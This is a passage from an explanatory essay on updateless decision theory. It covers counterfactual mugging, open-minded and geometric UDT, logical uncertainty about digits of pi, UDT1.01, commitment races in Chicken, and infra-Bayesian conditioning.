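For example, an agent could judge its policies by the beliefs it held 52 weeks ago. It would pay Omega $5,200 over a year and then stop, because its year-old beliefs would by then include the result of the toss. If Omega tossed a new coin each week, the agent would keep paying forever, because a year ago it didn't know how this week's coin would land. It would also stop deferring to the lizards about a year after ruling them out.

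At the start, this agent would prefer a different decision rule. It values each payment after the first year at $4,950, so it would bind itself to keep paying if it could. Demski imagines a critic who objects that an updateless agent ignores what looks best in its own branch only when it has a good reason, and that Eventual Learning requires it to disregard such reasons. Demski answers that a reason based on the prior is good only if the prior itself is good.

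An agent could instead keep the ordinary updateless rule and start with a prior in which no other world can depend on its behaviour forever. The critic replies that this prior would be a delusion unless reality also limits such dependence, and Demski concedes for the sake of argument that reality doesn't. He also doesn't endorse Eventual Learning as a requirement of rationality, and he leaves open whether any broad prior lets an ordinary updateless agent satisfy Learning-UDT.

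### Revising the prior without conditioning

Macé, Clifton and Kollin introduced the term "open-minded" in *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), which considers an agent that thinks of a new possibility after it has settled on a policy. In their example, Alice and her opponent play Chicken, a game in which each player can dare or swerve. Alice loses 1 if she swerves and her opponent dares, 10 if both dare, and nothing if she dares and her opponent swerves.

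Alice believes that her opponent predicts her policy perfectly and responds in his own interest, so she plans to dare whatever he does, expecting him to swerve. When he dares instead, it occurs to her for the first time that some opponents are crazy and dare regardless.

A closed-minded Alice ignores this thought and dares. An open-minded Alice asks what prior probability, c, she should have given to a crazy opponent, then picks the best policy under that prior. Always daring has an expected payoff of −10c and swerving when he dares has a payoff of −1, so she swerves if c is above 10%. If c is 5%, she dares, even though she can see that he is daring too and that they will crash, giving her −10. An Alice who conditioned on what she saw would swerve in either case. Open-minded updatelessness therefore revises the prior but still uses it to compare whole policies from the beginning.

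An open-minded agent can be exploited. If c is above 10%, a sane opponent can foresee that his daring will give Alice the idea of crazy opponents and make her swerve, so he dares. She then loses 1 to someone who would have swerved against a closed-minded Alice. Macé and colleagues prove that an agent cannot always be both optimal by its revised prior and safe from this kind of exploitation, and they prefer optimality. They leave the choice of revised prior to a separate theory. One proposal keeps the ratios between the probabilities of the old possibilities unchanged, but critics have pointed out that a new possibility may be evidence about the old ones.

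This version alone doesn't stop Alice from paying Omega every week. Seeing tails adds no possibility she hadn't thought of, so her prior still gives tails a 50% chance. Demski's 2024 proposal goes further and lets an agent revise its prior whenever it learns more about which prior it ought to have used.

Demski argues for this by imagining that we build an updateless AI with the right values and want to give it our own prior, but have only narrowed it down to two candidates. If the AI always treated the two as equally likely, it might sacrifice what we care about for the sake of beliefs we don't hold. We would want it to find out which candidate is ours and drop the other. He thinks we are in the same position, since we are still working out which prior we endorse.

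Accuracy can't be the only standard for such a prior. Once the coin has landed tails, the most accurate prior gives tails a probability of 100%, and an agent using it would never pay Omega. Demski suggests calling a coin fair if its toss fits naturally into a long series of tosses that comes out near half heads and has no pattern the agent could exploit. But he has no general rule for which facts should lead an agent to revise its prior. LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, last edited in May 2026, still says only that the approach allows some changes in probabilities without fully updating on the evidence.

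The proposal gives up the guarantee that the agent will keep to its original plan. Demski's critic predicts that the agent will therefore rewrite itself to be fully updateless. Demski replied in 2024 that he knew of no theorem showing that even a fully updateless agent would not modify itself, and that one with a broad and foolish prior probably would. Demski's *Understanding Trust* (2025) gives preliminary sketches of such theorems, known as tiling results, for agents that reason with probabilities.

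### Bargaining between possibilities

Demski also explores the idea of treating the policy as the result of a bargain between the possibilities in the prior. In his toy example, you start with $500 and Omega will come five times with the same coin. If each party would have nothing without an agreement, one solution from bargaining theory is to maximise the product of what the parties end up with.

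| Payments | Wealth on heads | Wealth on tails | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | $5,450 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | $10,400 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | $15,350 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | $20,300 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | $25,250 | 0 |

An agent that maximises the average pays all five times and is ruined if the coin lands tails. An agent that maximises the product pays twice and then refuses, which fits the intuition that the first few payments are reasonable and the hundredth is not.

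The result depends on what each side would have without an agreement. If tails could keep its $500, any payment would leave it worse off, so no agreement would include one. Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) uses what each hypothesis would get from an updateful policy as its fallback, and maximises the product of the gains over these fallbacks. Whether the agent pays in a single counterfactual mugging then depends on whether heads and tails count as two hypotheses or as one, "the coin is fair". In *Coherent care*, it similarly depends on how worlds are grouped.

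### When the coin is a fact of mathematics

Paying in the weekly mugging is harder to defend when a digit of pi replaces the coin, because if the digit is even, there is no branch, planet or possible toss in which it is odd. Yet the argument for paying seems to carry over. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* describes an AI that can't calculate the millionth digit of pi and has to write a program that can. Omega will ask the program for $100 if the digit is even, and will pay $10,000 if the digit is odd and the program would have paid on even. Writing a program that pays is therefore a bet that wins $10,000 on odd and loses $100 on even. If the AI gives odd and even equal probability, the bet is worth $4,950 on average. The AI therefore writes a program that pays despite having a proof that the digit is even, a fact as certain to the program as 2 + 2 = 4.

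One objection in the discussion is that the offer makes no sense. If the digit is odd, Omega has to work out what the program would do after verifying that the digit is even, but a program that checked would find it odd. A proposed repair has Omega compare the lengths of proofs. If "if the digit is even, the program pays" has a much shorter proof than "if the digit is even, the program refuses", Omega counts the program as paying.

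*Doubts about Updatelessness* argues that Omega can't isolate the false assumption in this way. A sophisticated reasoner may calculate digits of pi by many routes, including some that nobody would recognise as such, so Omega would have to falsify more and more of mathematics to deceive it about one digit. If Omega changes only the calculations it can identify, two agents with the same dispositions can get different rewards, because Omega may notice one agent's calculation of the digit and miss the other's. The essay concludes that the problem is unfair, and that it is more about control over Omega's calculation than about caring what happens in impossible worlds.

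Another difficulty is choosing the prior from which the agent starts. Demski asks how many primality tests an agent should apply before it decides whether to accept a mugging based on a large number. Suppose Omega pays $10,000 if a certain 100-digit number is prime and asks for $100 if it isn't. Paying is the better policy if the probability that the number is prime is above 1/101, or about 0.99%. About one in 230 of all 100-digit numbers is prime, so an agent that knows only the number's length refuses. If it notices that the number is odd, the probability rises to about 0.87% and it still refuses. If it also finds that the number isn't divisible by 3, the probability rises to about 1.3% and it pays. If it then finds that the number is divisible by 7, it knows that the number isn't prime, and it would refuse if it chose its policy now. The agent's policy therefore depends on which stage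 of the calculation supplies the prior, and no stage stands out as the right one.

An agent that stops calculating early may not understand the offer. One participant in a discussion with Demski modelled the mugging with an agent that can find short proofs, an Omega that can find medium ones, and a digit that takes a long proof to settle. The agent can prove what it will get if it pays, but it can't rule out that the digit has a medium proof. If the digit had one, Omega could prove "if the digit is even, the agent pays" just by proving that the digit is odd. Omega would then reward every agent, whether or not it would have paid. So the agent can't work out what refusing would get it. Demski replied that the agent could guess from experience that the digit is hard to calculate. That might help with this puzzle, but it doesn't determine when an agent should stop calculating.

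### Only upside, or mixed results

In 2018 Demski distinguished two kinds of case in which being updateless helps. In the first, the agent that makes the choice also gets the benefit, and Demski calls this kind of updatelessness all-upside. An example is Newcomb's problem with a predictor that has less computing power than the agent. If the agent calculates what the predictor has done before choosing, it will know what is in the closed box and take both boxes. A predictor that foresees this leaves the closed box empty, and the agent gets $1,000. If the agent settles on taking one box before doing the calculation, it gets $1,000,000.

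Counterfactual mugging is his example of the mixed kind, in which one possible self pays and another collects, so whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the odds between them. All-upside choices are good whatever the odds, so an agent can recognise them without first deciding which prior is right. The symmetric mugging counts as all-upside because always paying gains $9,900 on either result.

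In 2018, Demski roughly thought that we want all-upside updatelessness, and that the mixed kind fails when the uncertainty is about mathematics. In the prime number case, for example, the same agent accepts or refuses depending on when it stopped thinking.

*Doubts about Updatelessness* partly answers the question of when to stop. A first bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a second bit matches it 75% of the time. If the second bit is 0, Omega asks the agent for $1. If it is 1, Omega pays the agent $2, provided the agent would have paid on 0. An agent that always pays expects 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = $0.50. Another agent can look at the first bit before choosing its policy. If that bit is 1, paying is worth 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 1 = $1.25. If it is 0, paying is worth −$0.25, so the agent refuses. Looking raises its expected winnings to $0.625.

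The calculation assumes that Omega keeps the first bit fixed when it imagines the second bit coming out differently. If Omega changes both, an agent that refuses whenever the first bit is 0 gets no reward, and it does better to choose its policy without looking. The essay generalises this into a rule that an agent should condition on everything that stays the same in the predictor's counterfactual and choose a policy for the rest. The rule gives a definite answer for bits, but applying it to digits of pi requires knowing what else would stay the same if the digit were different, and the essay has just argued that this question is not well defined.

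### A bet after a proof

Conditioning on a proof may make an EDT agent count its evidence twice, as conditioning on an unreliable calculator can. A comment on Christiano's calculator bet, simplified in April 2026, constructs such a case. Y1 and Y2 are independent mathematical statements, each with a prior probability of 50%, and X is the statement that both are true. Of N copies of the agent, half try to prove Y1 and half try to prove Y2. Each copy succeeds if its statement is true, but has no time to try the other. You are a copy that has proved Y1, and someone offers you a bet that wins $1 if X is true and loses $L if X is false.

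After conditioning on Y1, you give X a probability of 50%. If X is true, all N copies have found a proof, and you expect them all to bet as you do. If X is false, Y2 must be false, so only the N/2 copies who worked on Y1 have a proof. You therefore value the bet at

0.5 × N − 0.5 × (N/2) × L,

and accept odds of up to 2:1.

By the prior, X is true with probability 1/4, and then N copies bet. Exactly one of the statements is true with probability 1/2, and then N/2 copies bet and lose. The policy of betting is worth

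1/4 × N − 1/2 × (N/2) × L = (N/4)(1 − L),

so the longest acceptable odds are 1:1. At 2:1, the copies expect to lose N/4 dollars between them.

An addition from May 2026 turns this into a Dutch book. Before you try to prove your statement, a bookmaker offers to pay you $1.10 if it is true and X is false, provided you pay him $1 if X is true. Once you have a proof, he offers to pay you $0.70 if X is true, provided you pay him $1.20 if X is false. You find both bets attractive, but together they lose you $0.30 if X is true and $0.10 if your statement is true and X is false. If your statement is false, you break even.

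Another participant recognised this as almost the same Dutch book as Conitzer's version with two Beauties, with finding a proof in place of waking in a white or black room. On this reading, the Dutch book doesn't depend on proofs, and would also work if the copies measured two independent physical constants. It fails if you think your choice is linked only to the copies that proved Y1, because then N/2 copies bet regardless of whether X is true. The participant who proposed the example also considers it weaker than the case against conditioning on observations, because unreliable instruments are common, while bets on a half-proved conjunction are rare and the copying lottery has no obvious mathematical counterpart.

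The example gives an EDT agent a reason to leave Y1 out of its probabilities when it adds up its copies' winnings. The agent still has to do mathematics, because even to calculate with the prior it must work out how X is related to Y1 and Y2, and how many copies bet in each case.

### Calculations that no plan covers

In *UDT1.01*, Diffractor (2024) generalises this point by separating two kinds of observation. A plannable observation, such as a falling barometer, is one the agent can write down a response to in advance. An unplanned observation is one the agent reacts to without having done so. Many unplanned observations come from the agent's own thinking, such as an estimate of how its conduct in wartime affects the chance of war. The agent needs such estimates to choose a policy, and different estimates would lead it to a different choice.

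The agent could also try to plan for the results of its own calculations, by listing every possible result and a response to each. But working out how good each response is would take further calculations, whose results it would not have planned for. Diffractor concludes that no agent can choose a sensible policy for everything in advance, and that agents have to learn how to be updateless.

Diffractor replaces full updatelessness with a more modest standard. An agent that uses observations it didn't plan for should never do worse, by its own estimate, than it would by committing to an action that ignores them. Diffractor derives a method that meets this standard by repeatedly making small improvements to how the agent acts. The proof needs strong assumptions, and the method doesn't work if the estimates come directly from a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical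 statements and improves them as it computes.

In his essay, Soto draws a less hopeful conclusion from the same limitation, responding to the claim that superintelligent AIs will avoid conflict by being updateless. In Chicken, a player who waits to see what the other does can always avoid a crash, but anyone who knows this can dare and win. A player who commits to daring can't be exploited this way, and the commitment works best if it comes before the other player's.

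Suppose yielding loses 1 unit of utility, a crash loses 10, and each of two players starts out 95% sure that the other will yield. Committing to dare then has an expected loss of 0.5, so it is the best policy by each player's prior. Both commit, and they crash. If they had thought for longer, they might have found out that they were alike, but each had a reason not to let its choice depend on what it might learn. Soto therefore sees a trade-off, because an agent that lets its action depend on more information can respond better to what it finds but also gives others more power over what it does.

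Yudkowsky replies that updateless agents don't fear information, but this doesn't solve the problem. Soto agrees that such an agent can learn whatever it likes and that the question is which facts its action should depend on. But the agent has to answer that question from its prior, and agents with different priors may give conflicting answers. Open-minded updatelessness would help the two players if they revised their priors in time, though Macé and colleagues' example of Alice shows how a cleverer opponent can exploit that.

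A reader of Soto's essay suggested being updateless about observations but updating on all calculations. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking. It loses money in some muggings based on mathematics, but the reader expects these to be rare, and the agent could sometimes get around them by committing in advance. Soto objects that philosophers have long doubted whether there is a sharp line between learning from logic and learning from experience, and that an agent might still gain by committing before other agents finish their calculations.

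### Conditioning that remembers the other branches

Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's infra-Bayesian theory, which they began publishing in 2020, shows that an agent can condition on what it sees and still keep to the best ex ante plan. The agent has a set of probability distributions and chooses the policy with the best worst case, like the doctor who doesn't know how her patient's address is related to the disease. When it observes o, it keeps two things for each distribution P in the set: the probabilities of the worlds in which it observes o, and a constant,

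b_P = Σ P(w) · U(w, π),

where the sum runs over the worlds in which it observes something else. This is the expected utility its plan π brings in the branches left behind. The agent then values an action a at

min_P [ Σ P(w) · u(w, a) + b_P ],

with the sum now running over the worlds in which it does observe o. Kosoy and Appel also shift and rescale the result, which doesn't affect the ranking of actions.

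The doctor's plan was to treat for flu at either address, and she has just learnt that the patient lives in the north. Her worst-case expected losses are:

| Treatment for a northern patient | Conditioning each distribution | Also counting the south |
|---|---|---|
| Flu | 1 | 1/3 |
| Tuberculosis | 1 | 1 |
| Toss a coin | 1/2 | 2/3 |

If she also counts her plan's losses in the south, she follows the plan instead of tossing a coin, because no distribution in her set assigns tuberculosis to every patient at both addresses. She calculates the ex ante worst case of the whole plan, so a plan that was best before the observation is still best after it. With a single prior, b_P is the same for every action and the method reduces to ordinary conditioning.

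Kosoy and Appel extend this to predictors by including a separate hypothesis for each policy that Omega might have predicted, and assuming that the agent gets an unlimited reward if it proves the prediction wrong. An agent that considers the worst case can then disregard wrong predictions. After tails in counterfactual mugging, an agent that pays must consider the hypothesis that Omega predicted payment, in which b_P includes the prize on heads. Paying therefore keeps its ex ante value of $4,950, so the agent pays even after conditioning on tails.

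The device fails if nothing could expose a wrong prediction. With transparent boxes and a perfect Omega, an agent that would leave the small box has to consider the hypothesis that Omega predicted it would take both. The large box is then always empty, so the agent can never prove Omega wrong, and it receives $1,000. Taking both boxes has the same worst case. If Omega fills the wrong box 1% of the time, the agent could expose the mistake, so it leaves the small box.

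In the weekly mugging, an infra-Bayesian agent that knows the coin is fair pays forever, because each week's choice still affects the value of the heads branch. The method therefore doesn't resolve Demski's complaint about learning. A commenter on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* recommends reasoning about physics from a fixed prior, but learning about logic from results, as a statistician learns from frequencies. Such an agent would keep paying when the bet depends on the coin, but would eventually stop when it depends on the digit of pi. The commenter expects this approach to imply something like Eventual Learning, but hasn't yet proved it.
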